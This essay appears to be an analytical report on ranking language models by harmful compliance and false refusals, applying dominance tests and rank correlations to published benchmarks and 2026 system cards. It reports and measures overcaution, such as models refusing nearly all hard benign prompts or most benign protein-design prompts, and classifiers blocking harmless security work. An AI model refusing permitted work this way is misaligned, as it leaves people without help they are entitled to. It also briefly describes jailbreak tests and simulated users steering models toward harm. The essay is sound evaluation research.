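Harmful answers can injure people, while a false refusal is usually an inconvenience. A test that lets a small rise in false refusals cancel a large drop in harm may therefore seem to give false refusals too much weight. Even Röttger and colleagues, who designed XSTest to expose false refusals, say the two problems aren't equivalent. For many uses, they think it reasonable to accept some false refusals if the model becomes significantly safer. For example, a model might refuse to describe a massacre for a television script because otherwise anyone could get dangerous instructions by claiming to be writing fiction.

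The dominance test looks too strict in one case from their own results. They tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, with and without a system prompt telling it to behave safely. The prompt cut the share of unsafe questions it fully complied with from 64% to 3.5%, but raised the share of safe questions it fully refused from 0.8% to 9.6%. Most developers would accept that trade, but the test leaves the two versions unranked.

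The objection is right that harm matters more, but a rule based on it needs a number for how much more. Two people who agree with the phrases "some" false refusals and "significantly" safer may still disagree about a particular pair of models, because neither phrase gives a number. The intersection approach makes the minimum explicit. The version of Mistral with the safety prompt ranks higher at any k from 1 down to about 0.15, so this case needs only a very weak assumption about the importance of harm. A dominance verdict holds for everyone, whereas this ranking is guaranteed to hold only for people who accept that assumption.

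Although the test is strict, it can still rank some of these models. On XSTest, GPT-4 fully complied with one of the 200 unsafe questions (0.5%) and fully refused 6.4% of the safe ones. It safety-dominates Mistral with the safety prompt, and we can accept that ranking without deciding how bad a false refusal is.

### Why a model that refuses almost everything stays undominated

The opposite complaint is that the test is too easy on extreme models. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard benign prompts in OR-Bench. It also complied with 0.0% of the toxic ones, and each of the other 31 models had a higher rate. So no model can safety-dominate it, and none of the 31 Pareto-dominates it. This puts Claude 2.1 on the frontier, even though it behaves almost exactly like a program that refuses everything on these prompts.

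This follows from the cost theorem, because any rival that gives even a little harmful help costs more than Claude 2.1 once H is high enough, and the test sets no upper limit on H. By the rates in Cui and colleagues' tables, Claude 2.1 has a lower cost than GPT-4 Turbo once the weight on harm is more than about 25 times the weight on refusals. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 30% of the toxic prompts but is also on the frontier, because its false refusal rate of 3.0% is the lowest of all 32 models.

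The hard prompts make the problem look worse than it is on the full benign set, where Claude 2.1 refused 52.9% of prompts. But that is still the highest refusal rate Cui and colleagues report for the full set, and Claude 2.1 would be undominated there too.

A better reply is to set a maximum weight on harm as well as a minimum. Someone who thinks harm never deserves more than 20 times the weight of refusals can rank GPT-4 Turbo above Claude 2.1. A developer can also exclude any model that refuses more than, for example, half of benign prompts before running the test. Both fixes need a number that the dominance test doesn't supply, and whoever chooses that number should disclose that it was their choice.

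### Putting harm strictly first

A different rule, which ranks models by harmful compliance and uses false refusals only to break ties, would leave almost no pairs unranked. It has no cycles, and it agrees with dominance on every pair that dominance ranks. It also reflects a view that many people hold about the worst cases, that giving out one working recipe for a nerve agent is worse than refusing any number of cooking questions.

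The rule puts Claude 2.1 first on the published OR-Bench rates. Each of the top ten models refused at least 80% of the hard benign prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, which refused 12.7% of them and complied with 3.5% of the toxic prompts, comes thirteenth. Exact ties on harm are rare, so false refusals decide the order in only eight of the 496 pairs formed by the 32 models. For almost every pair, the rule gives the same order as ignoring false refusals. This leaves open how many of those pairwise rankings dominance would support.

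Very small differences can decide the order. On XSTest, the harm-first rule ranks the original Llama 2, with a 38% false refusal rate, above GPT-4, with 6.4%, because GPT-4 answered one unsafe question, giving arguments for why people on benefits shouldn't have children. Röttger and colleagues would accept extra false refusals for a significant gain in safety, but a difference of one answer in 200 is hard to call significant.

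As k grows without limit, the intersection approach becomes the harm-first rule. For the 32 OR-Bench models, any weight on harm more than 325 times the weight on refusals reproduces the harm-first order exactly. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, that means treating one harmful answer as worse than about 32,000 false refusals. Some people may accept that figure for prompts about weapons of mass destruction, but it is much harder to defend for the prompt about public sex, and the rule applies the same priority to both.

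Taken literally, the rule would also stop anyone from releasing a useful model. A program that refuses everything ranks above every model that has given a harmful answer, so a developer who releases one of those models has accepted some risk of harm in exchange for usefulness.

A more workable way to prioritize preventing harm is to cap the harmful compliance rate and pick the model with the fewest false refusals among those within the cap. The Neyman-Pearson criterion in statistics swaps the two errors, capping the false alarm rate and maximizing the detection rate. Provost and Fawcett point out that the best choice can change with the cap. Using the OR-Bench results, a developer with a 5% cap would pick GPT-4 Turbo, which has a 12.7% false refusal rate. With a 1% cap, the developer would pick Llama 2 7B, which refused 87.4% of the hard benign prompts.

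## How much of a published safety ranking survives the test?

A ranking by harmful compliance alone orders any two models whose rates differ. The dominance test confirms that order only if the higher-ranked model also refuses no more benign prompts than the lower-ranked one. The survival share is the share of strictly ordered pairs that pass this test.

When a pair of models fails the check, the two are incomparable because one is less harmful but the other wrongly refuses fewer benign prompts. If few pairs pass, most of the leaderboard's pairwise claims hold only for people who think the drop in harm is worth the extra false refusals. A low pass rate is not evidence that the leaderboard measured harm badly.

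The table below shows the results of applying the test to three published tables that give both error rates. None of the studies reports a survival share, so these figures come from comparing every pair of models in each table.

| Published table | Models | Strictly ordered pairs | Surviving pairs | Survival share | Models on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 26 | 325 | 67 | 21% | 8 |
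| OR-Bench (toxic set and hard benign subset) | 32 | 488 | 62 | 13% | 11 |
| May 2026 audit (OR-Bench prompts) | 22 | 221 | 86 | 39% | 2 |

### FORTRESS

Knight and colleagues published FORTRESS in June 2025. Its leaderboard orders 26 models by average risk score, used here as a proxy for the harmful compliance rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest score, 12.96, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 16.01. The leaderboard ties them for first, but the survival count uses the scores, so it treats Claude 3.5 Sonnet as ranked above o3.

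Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refuses 21.07% of the benign prompts, more than any other model in the table, so it dominates none of the 25 models below it. The second-ranked model, o3, refuses 7.42% of them and dominates only Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The two models that dominate the most others are further down the harm ranking. Claude Opus 4 in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons in writing before answering, is eighth on harm, refuses 1.89% of benign prompts and dominates 11 models. Llama 3.1 70B is fourteenth on harm, but it refuses just 1.09% of benign prompts and also dominates 11 models. Together these two account for about a third of the surviving pairs.

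In this table, the verdicts are least secure where the gaps in harm are widest. If we split the 26 models into the 13 with the lowest harm scores and the 13 with the highest, only 11 of the 169 pairs with one model from each half survive (7%), compared with 56 of the 156 pairs within a half (36%). Models that are far apart on harm usually also differ in how readily they refuse prompts of any kind, so the less harmful one tends to have the higher false refusal rate. Models with similar harm scores differ less in this respect, and either one can have the higher false refusal rate.

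The frontier includes both ends of the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is on it because it has the lowest harm score. DeepSeek R1 has the highest harm score (74.39) but is also on the frontier because it refuses only 0.49% of benign prompts.

A longer list on the same leaderboard covers 57 models, including some from 2026, but gives only their harm scores. Two of the newer models, Muse Spark (20.22) and Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking (20.52), come just ahead of Llama 3.1 405B (20.61). Either would dominate Llama if it refused no more than 6.03% of the benign prompts, but the list doesn't show whether either does.

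### OR-Bench

For their 2025 paper, Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from 2023 and 2024. They sent each model the prompts without a system prompt and had GPT-4 decide whether each answer to a toxic or hard benign prompt was a refusal. Eight of the 496 pairs of models tie on toxic prompts, which leaves 488 in strict order.

The most cautious models do worst in the survival count. The ten with the lowest harmful compliance rates are the Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 models, the Llama 2 models, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 9B. Ranking by harm alone puts one of these ten above another model in 259 pairs, but dominance supports only five of those rankings, all between two of the ten. None of the ten therefore dominates any of the other 22 models.

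Most of the surviving pairs come from the middle of the ranking. One of the four GPT-4 models in the table is the dominant model in 33 of the 62 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo dominates 13 models, including Llama 3 8B, three Qwen models and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### The May 2026 audit

The third table comes from Al Hasan and Biswas, who audited open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used OR-Bench, XSTest and two other benchmarks: ToxiGen, which contains hate speech about demographic groups, and BOLD, which contains mostly harmless prompts about groups of people, drawn from Wikipedia. The models produced more than 7.1 million responses. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, graded each response, and the main results use Llama's labels.

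The paper refers to 21 models, but its full results table has 22 rows. The survival count uses all 22 rows and only the OR-Bench columns. The five models that gave no harmful help tie with one another, which removes ten pairs.

Qwen-2.5-32B, one of those five, dominates 15 of the 17 models that gave any harmful help. The two exceptions, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, refused even fewer benign prompts. Mistral-7B is the only other model on the frontier, because it also dominates DeepSeek-R1-32B. Qwen-2.5-32B and its two siblings, the 7B and 72B versions, are the dominant model in 39 of the 86 surviving pairs. (Qwen-2.5-32B was also one of the two graders, but it didn't produce the labels behind these figures.)

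### From rank correlation to survival share

A standard statistic gives the survival share directly. Suppose a table has n models and no ties, so that there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is concordant if the model with less harm also has fewer false refusals, and discordant if it has more. Let C be the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant ones. Kendall's rank correlation between the two error rates is:

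τ = (C − D) / N

Every pair is one or the other, so D = N − C. Substituting this gives τ = 2C/N − 1, and therefore:

C/N = (1 + τ) / 2

Dominance ranks exactly the concordant pairs, so C/N is the share of the ranking that survives. If the two error rates always rise and fall together, τ is 1 and the whole ranking survives. If they are unrelated, τ is 0 and half of it survives. If a lower error rate on harmful prompts always comes with more false refusals, τ is −1 and none of it survives. In the audit's five-model example, dominance ranked five pairs and left five incomparable, so τ is 0.

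The three published tables contain a few ties. With the usual adjustment for ties, τ is −0.60 for FORTRESS, −0.75 for OR-Bench and −0.22 for the audit. The formula then predicts survival shares of 20%, 13% and 39%, all within a percentage point of the direct counts.

Cui and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between models' rates of refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. A model errs when it complies with a toxic prompt or refuses a safe one, so the correlation between the two error rates is −0.89. This number can't replace τ in the formula because it is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on how far apart two models' ranks are, while τ depends only on their order. Using −0.89 for τ would predict that about 5% of the ranking survives, less than half the true share.

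Two hypothetical tables show what raises or lowers τ. In the first, all the models are equally good at telling harmful prompts from benign ones, and each refuses any prompt that looks more dangerous than its cutoff. Only the cutoffs differ. A model with a lower cutoff refuses more harmful prompts and more benign ones, so every pair is discordant and τ is −1. In the second table, the models are equally cautious, but some are better at telling the prompts apart and so make fewer errors of both kinds. Every pair is then concordant and τ is 1.

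Real models differ in both caution and skill. The survival share of 13% suggests that the models in OR-Bench differ much more in caution, which fits Cui and colleagues' conclusion that most of them gain safety by wrongly refusing more benign prompts.

### Why the three shares differ

Part of OR-Bench's low share could come from its choice of benign prompts. Cui and colleagues put a prompt in the hard subset if at least three of six named models refused it. Three of the six (Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are among the ten models with the lowest harmful compliance, and their refusals alone could put a prompt in the subset. Selecting prompts this way raises the false refusal rates of cautious models like these in particular, which pushes τ towards −1.

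On the full set of 80,000 benign prompts, Llama 2 70B refuses 13.9% and Llama 2 7B refuses 16.5%. On the hard subset, which the 70B model helped to select, it refuses 96.0% and the 7B model refuses 87.4%. The 70B model also complies with slightly fewer toxic prompts (0.3% against 0.4%), so it dominates the 7B model on the full set but not on the hard subset. Cui and colleagues noticed the reversal and suspected that the way they built the subset had caused it.

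Selection explains only part of the low share, however. Cui and colleagues report full-set refusal rates for 20 of the 32 models, which form 183 strictly ordered pairs. By a count from their tables, 21 of these pairs survive on the full set (11%), compared with 13 on the hard subset (7%). Eight of the 21 involve a single poor performer, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. (Both shares are lower than the 13% for all 32 models because the 20 don't include any of the GPT-4 models.)

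The audit also seems to have used the full set, since its margins of error are about as narrow as 80,000 prompts would give. So 11% is the fairer figure to compare with its 39%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

The definition of harm probably explains some of the difference between the OR-Bench and audit results. OR-Bench counts every direct answer to a toxic prompt as harmful, so a model can lower its harm rate there only by refusing more. In the audit, a model can also lower its harm rate by giving safe answers, without refusing more. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies, has a harm rate of 9.0% in OR-Bench and 0.46% in the audit, though differences in grading may also account for some of that gap.

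The share of pairs that survive also depends on which models are tested. Cui and colleagues tested mostly well-known models from eight families. Al Hasan and Biswas included smaller regional models from India, Korea, Japan, Europe and the Middle East, some of which do badly on both rates. Such a model adds many surviving pairs, because almost any model ranked above it will dominate it. Airavata, for example, has 15 models above it on harm, and all 15 dominate it. Without Airavata, 71 of 200 pairs survive, or about 36%. Adding a few more poor models would raise the share without making the ranking of the good ones more reliable. The share therefore describes the set of models tested and shouldn't be quoted as a property of the benchmark.

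### How unrelated are the two errors?

Al Hasan and Biswas's main result is that the two error rates are almost uncorrelated across their models (r = −0.032). They call the two failures "effectively orthogonal" and conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful requests. If that were right, about half of the ranking should survive the dominance test. Only 39% does, so their table contains more of a trade-off than the correlation suggests.

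The reported r is Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line. A single outlier can change it a lot. Airavata is an outlier because it refuses 40.70% of benign prompts, while no other model refuses more than 11.12%. It also has an above-average harm rate, which hides a pattern among the other models, where those that refuse more benign prompts tend to have lower harm rates. Recalculated from all 22 rows of the published table, r is −0.02, but it falls to −0.38 without Airavata. Kendall's τ uses only the order of the models, so it changes much less, from −0.22 to −0.29.

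With only 21 models, a correlation of −0.03 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.46 to 0.41. I think the audit supports a weaker claim than the one its authors make. A model can have a low false refusal rate without a high harm rate, as the Qwen-2.5 models show, but across these models, those with lower false refusal rates still tend to have higher harm rates.

### Ranking by refusals instead of harm

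Some comparisons rank models by how often they refuse, assuming that a safer model refuses more. Weidener and colleagues tested this assumption in May 2026. They sent the 141 protein-design prompts in RefusalBench to 19 models, five times each, and had three other language models classify the responses. The share of prompts refused across all three risk levels ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

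They conclude that this overall refusal rate misranks the models, and they use Youden's J to show it. J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Here, that is the share of dual-use prompts (those about research that could be misused) that a model refuses, minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that answers everything scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1.

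The table shows six of the 19 models. The last two columns use a separate set of 15 control prompts, described below, instead of the dual-use prompts.

| Model | All prompts refused (%) | Benign refused (%) | Dual-use refused (%) | J | Control refused (%) | J with control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 0.038 | 100.0 | 0.085 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6 | 32.3 | 100.0 | 0.677 | 100.0 | 0.677 |
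| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 0.298 | 100.0 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 0.787 | 100.0 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7 | 4.3 | 42.1 | 0.379 | 10.7 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8 | 3.8 | 17.0 | 0.132 | 96.0 | 0.922 |

Kimi K2.6 ranks first by overall refusal rate, but its J is close to zero because it refuses benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by overall refusal rate and first by J.

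An overall refusal rate can also put two models in the wrong order, which a ranking by harm never does. Kimi ranks first by overall refusals, and the four Claude models in the study rank second to fifth. But each Claude model dominates Kimi, because it refuses more dual-use prompts and fewer benign ones. Kimi ranks first because the overall rate counts each refusal of a benign prompt in the model's favour.

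J doesn't have this fault. If h is the share of risky prompts that a model fails to refuse and f is its false refusal rate, then:

J = (1 − h) − f = 1 − (h + f)

If one model dominates another, its h is lower and its f is no higher, so its J must be higher. But J also ranks every incomparable pair whose sums h + f differ, by giving the two errors equal weight. With equal weights, Grok ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's rate of failing to refuse dual-use prompts is 18.3 percentage points lower than Grok's, but its rate of refusing benign prompts is 29.3 points higher. Sonnet would rank above Grok if failing to refuse a dual-use prompt had more than about 1.6 times the weight of refusing a benign one.

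Answering a dual-use prompt isn't always an error, though. One of these prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might also be a first step toward an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote the 15 control prompts, which ask outright for help making something more harmful and give no medical or defensive purpose. Grok, Sonnet and five other models refused all 15 every time. Grok refuses the fewest benign prompts of the seven, so it Pareto-dominates the other six without safety-dominating them.

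A survival count can use either set of risky prompts if every answer other than a refusal counts as harmful compliance. By a count from Weidener and colleagues' tables, 30 of 163 strictly ordered pairs survive with the dual-use prompts (18%) and 28 of 147 with the control prompts (19%). The shares are almost the same, but the verdict on some pairs depends on the prompt set. GPT-5.4 Mini refuses more dual-use prompts than Gemini 3.1 Pro but also slightly more benign ones, so neither dominates the other. With the control prompts, Gemini dominates because it refuses far more of them and slightly fewer benign prompts.

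The count also depends on how partial answers are scored. Grok and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied fully with 16.2% of the dual-use prompts. Gemini gave partial help, with warnings or omissions, on another 64.3%, and Grok on another 2.1%. If partial help counts as harmful, Grok dominates Gemini. If only full compliance counts, the two tie on harm and Grok's only advantage is its lower false refusal rate. Nine of the 18 models that Weidener and colleagues classify as frontier models (the most advanced ones) refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help on at least a tenth of them.

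### The same pattern in 2026 models

The models in FORTRESS and OR-Bench are old, and their successors may have escaped the trade-off. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts written by experts. A model should refuse 398 of these when they come from the general public. They include requests for ways to obtain dangerous pathogens and 149 prompts about dual-use research that the authors would let verified scientists ask. The other 144 are harmless, although many concern subjects close to the dangerous ones. Each model was given every prompt ten times, and a response counted as an answer if it contained the substance of what the user requested.

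The models varied widely in how often they refused harmful prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts.

The top of this ranking looks much like the top of the OR-Bench ranking. Only Claude models, eight of them, refused more than 90% of the harmful prompts. All eight also refused more than 10% of the harmless prompts, while no other developer's model refused more than 5%. So none of the eight dominates any other developer's model. Neither of the top two models dominates the other, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered fewer harmful prompts than Claude Opus 4.7 (3.6% against 4.5%) but refused more harmless ones (23.7% against 21.3%).

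The dominance test can order some of the models ranked below the Claude models. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the harmful prompts and answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones. It dominates the smaller GPT-5 nano, which refused 59.6% and answered fewer than 98%. Many of the other models are within two percentage points of one another on the harmless prompts, where one point is about 1.4 of the 144 prompts. Among these models, a dominance verdict can depend on how a model handles one or two borderline prompts.

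The false refusals of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were concentrated in biology subjects close to the dangerous ones. Marshall and colleagues take this as a sign that developers could reduce false refusals by drawing the boundary around dangerous subjects more carefully.

A follow-up on July 2, 2026, repeated the test on four models first tested in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the harmful prompts, up from 45.5%, while its score on the harmless prompts changed by at most about two points. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter on Google's service, which had produced none in May. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusals of harmful prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. The two models therefore swapped places in a ranking by harm within weeks, under the same names. Any count of how much of a ranking of hosted models survives the test should therefore include the test date as well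 as a list of the models.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) extend the FORTRESS design to Korean in *ROK-FORTRESS*. Their 1,235 paired tasks vary both the language and the setting, for example by replacing an American military site with a Korean one. They tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several built for Korean users. They also weight each harmful detail in a response from 1 to 3 by how dangerous it is. This weighted score can replace the harmful compliance rate in a dominance test, which partly answers the objection that the test treats all harmful answers as equally bad.

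The paper's main finding is that models tend to give less harmful help when the request is in Korean, so on the harm score alone, the same model looks safer in Korean than in English. A dominance test would treat the two languages as two setups of one model and check whether it also refuses more benign prompts in Korean. The paper measures over-refusal but reports it in an appendix and bases its main comparisons on the harm scores.

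Lee and colleagues observe a trade-off between safety and over-refusal in their own results and in KSAFE-MM, another Korean benchmark, which combines text with images. On the part of KSAFE-MM specific to Korean culture, the fewest attacks succeeded against the Korean model HyperCLOVA X, which also had the highest refusal rate. If it also refuses benign prompts most often, it is in the same position as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on FORTRESS, which ranks first by harm but dominates none of the models below it.

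## Does a new model dominate the one it replaces?

A developer that replaces one model with another usually claims that the new one is at least as safe. This claim is easier to check than a ranking of rival companies' models, because the developer can send both versions the same prompts and grade the answers the same way. The results often appear in a system card, the developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests.

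Anthropic's 2026 cards give both error rates for new models and their predecessors. In the two releases below, neither the new model nor the old one dominates. OpenAI claims a form of dominance for its September release, but one of its two measures isn't a refusal rate.

### Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, includes results for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, includes results for Fable 5. The harmful prompts and the benign ones, which a model should answer, cover the same 16 policy areas in the same seven languages.

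Anthropic tests each model in two setups. One is the API, which software developers use to send prompts to a model, with no system prompt. The other is claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, with that site's system prompt. Anthropic reports the share of harmful prompts that got a harmless response. The harmful compliance rates below are 100% minus that share.

| New model against old | Setup | Harmful compliance (%) | False refusals (%) | Verdict |
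|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against Opus 4.8 | API | 3.66 against 2.54 | 0.09 against 0.35 | incomparable |
| Opus 5 against Opus 4.8 | claude.ai | 1.46 against 1.21 | 0.47 against 0.55 | incomparable |
| Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 | API | 5.33 against 3.06 | 0.00 against 0.01 | incomparable |
| Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 | claude.ai | 0.47 against 0.46 | 0.34 against 0.59 | incomparable |

In all four rows, the new model gives harmful help more often and refuses fewer benign prompts. (When Anthropic calls Opus 5 "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8, it means that their results are similar.)

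Both Fable verdicts depend on a difference of 0.01 percentage points. On claude.ai, the difference is in harmful compliance, for which Anthropic gives margins of error of 0.08 and 0.07 points. If the two rates were equal, Fable 5.1 would Pareto-dominate Fable 5. On the API, the difference is in false refusals. If those rates were equal, Fable 5 would safety-dominate Fable 5.1.

The September card also has API results for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next version in November, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic left those safeguards out of these tests, but the results still differ. Mythos 5 has rates of 2.91% and 0.03%, against 3.06% and 0.01% for Fable 5, so neither dominates the other.

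A minimum weight on harm settles most of these cases. If harm counts at least as much as false refusals (k = 1), Opus 4.8 ranks above Opus 5 in both setups, and Fable 5 ranks above Fable 5.1 on the API. On claude.ai the two Fable models stay unranked, because Fable 5 scores better only if harm counts more than about 25 times as much as false refusals.

The rise in harmful compliance may be less serious than it looks. On the API, Fable 5.1 also gave harmful help more often than Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to prompts about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades these answers conservatively, and many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use. Someone who regards such advice as harm reduction would count fewer errors against the new model.

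### Why results from different cards don't mix

Fable 5 has the same API rates in both cards but different claude.ai rates. On claude.ai, its harmful compliance rate was 1.49% in July and 0.46% in September, and its false refusal rate was 0.49% in July and 0.59% in September.

The September card alone doesn't support the conclusion that Fable 5.1 dominates Fable 5. Comparing Fable 5.1's September results with Fable 5's July results would lead to that conclusion, since 0.47% is below 1.49% and 0.34% is below 0.49%. Using the September figures instead of the July ones also changes how Opus 5 compares with Fable 5 on claude.ai. Opus 5 dominates Fable 5 by the July figures but is incomparable with it by the September ones, although Opus 5's own rates didn't change.

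Anthropic attributes differences between cards to routine updates of its evaluations. A revised system prompt for Fable 5 could also explain them, because only that model's claude.ai results changed much. Either way, a comparison needs both models' results from the same card.

Developers also change the tests. In September, Anthropic replaced its tests on influence operations, such as networks of fake social media accounts, and began to count partial help as harmful. For Sonnet 5, it updated its tests on tracking and surveillance. The old and new models can still be compared if the developer runs both on the new test. The developer can also keep the old test and add a harder one, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

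The influence tests use long conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm. Anthropic reports how often the model behaved appropriately throughout, but gives no false refusal rate alongside these results. Without that rate, the results can show that a new model resists pressure better than the old one, but not that it dominates the old one.

The rates in the table also leave out the classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content and can block an exchange. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts on the API, but Anthropic expects the model's cybersecurity classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work. It says they trigger less often on harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A security engineer choosing between these models would need false refusal rates that include the classifiers.

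### OpenAI's claim of a Pareto improvement

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims a "Pareto improvement" in responding safely to unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. This is a claim that the new model Pareto-dominates the old one.

A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows Astra dominating both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own measures. One is how often a model handles harmful requests safely, which is roughly 100% minus the harmful compliance rate. The other is helpfulness on legitimate requests. The chart is weaker evidence that Astra has a lower false refusal rate, because a model can become more helpful without refusing less, for example by giving fuller answers or by no longer opening them with a lecture. OpenAI says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and also adds fewer judgmental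 caveats, but the helpfulness score combines the two.

The choice of prompts may also favour the new model. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 10% of all prompts, but not the same 10%. If testers keep only the prompts that the old model got wrong, it fails all of them, while the new model might fail only a tenth. The new model then looks far better, although the two are equally good overall. OpenAI's selection is less extreme, and fixing known failures is useful, but the size of the improvement on such prompts is weak evidence of improvement in ordinary use. If the benign prompts were chosen in the same way, selection alone could produce an apparent improvement on both harmful and benign prompts.

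OpenAI makes a similar point about its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It says older models are expected to score lower on these tests because the prompts were made to defeat those models. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data, so previous exposure to the same attacker can't fully explain Astra's high scores.

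Some published improvements cover only harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing that Astra dominates GPT-5.6 Sol would also require both models' false refusal rates on benign cybersecurity requests.

### A new cutoff or better judgement?

A new version can differ from the old one in caution, in skill at telling harmful prompts from benign ones, or both. A simple model from signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines distinguish signal from noise, separates caution from skill.

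Suppose every prompt looks dangerous to some degree. For benign prompts, the apparent danger follows a bell curve centred on 0. For harmful prompts, it follows a bell curve of the same width centred on d. The width (standard deviation) of each curve is 1. The language model withholds help when the apparent danger is above a cutoff c. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the two error rates are:

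f = 1 − Φ(c)

h = Φ(c − d)

Changing only the cutoff shifts a model along the trade-off between f and h. One rises as the other falls, so the two versions are always incomparable.

An improvement on both rates requires a larger d. To see why, let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(h) is the point with a share h of the bell curve below it. Solving the two equations for d gives:

d = −z(h) − z(f)

If the new version has a lower h and an f no higher than before, −z(h) goes up and −z(f) doesn't go down, so d is larger. But a version with a larger d can still be incomparable with its predecessor if the developer has also moved the cutoff far enough.

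The claude.ai system prompt acts much like a change of cutoff. It lowers harmful compliance and raises false refusals for every model that Anthropic tested with and without it. Opus 4.8's harmful compliance rate falls from 2.54% to 1.21%, and its false refusal rate rises from 0.35% to 0.55%. The formula gives a d of about 4.7 without the prompt and 4.8 with it, so nearly all of the change is in caution.

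On claude.ai, the same calculation gives a d of about 4.8 for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is slightly more permissive but no better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. On the API, d rises from about 4.7 to 4.9, so Opus 5 may be a little better at telling them apart as well as more permissive. These figures are rough because, with error rates this low, they depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where the assumption about the curves' shape is least reliable.

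A developer can give one model several refusal cutoffs. OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can be made more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. If the stricter setting reduces harmful answers but blocks more legitimate work, neither setting dominates the other.

### Claude Opus 4.7 on protein-design prompts

Extra caution doesn't always reduce harm. Weidener and colleagues planned in advance to compare three successive Claude models, Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, on RefusalBench's protein-design prompts. Opus 4.7 discriminated much less between risk levels. Its J, the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused, was 65% lower than that of the earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use prompts.

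All the Claude models in the study refused more than 95% of the dual-use prompts, so nearly all of the fall in J must come from refusals of benign prompts. No model in the study had a J above 0.787, so a fall of 65% leaves Opus 4.7 with at most about 0.28. To score that low while refusing more than 95% of the dual-use prompts, it must have refused at least two-thirds of the benign ones.

The older versions therefore Pareto-dominate Opus 4.7 on these prompts. They also dominate it when harm is measured on the control prompts, which ask outright for help making something more harmful. Each of the three versions refused those prompts in all 75 trials, so they tie on harm, and the older versions have fewer false refusals. Opus 4.7 had almost no room to improve on harm, so any extra caution could only add false refusals.

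The cause may lie outside the model. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and every refusal of a control prompt came back as filtered content. They think this pattern reflects the service they used to reach the models more than the models' own reasoning. If so, the comparison is between three versions of a service, and Anthropic could change the result without training a new model.

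In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the looser filter lets through no more harmful answers than the old one, the updated service Pareto-dominates the earlier one. To safety-dominate it, the updated service would also have to reduce harm.

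### The earlier record

Older benchmarks allow more comparisons because they include several generations of models from the same developers. The table below uses harm scores and false refusal rates from Knight and colleagues' 2025 FORTRESS leaderboard. The verdicts are calculated from those scores, with models paired by product line.

| New model against old | Harm score | False refusals (%) | Verdict |
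|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini against o3-mini | 21.49 against 30.05 | 5.14 against 5.65 | new dominates |
| o3 against o1 | 16.01 against 19.38 | 7.42 against 5.05 | incomparable |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet against 3.5 Sonnet | 38.01 against 12.96 | 4.45 against 21.07 | incomparable |
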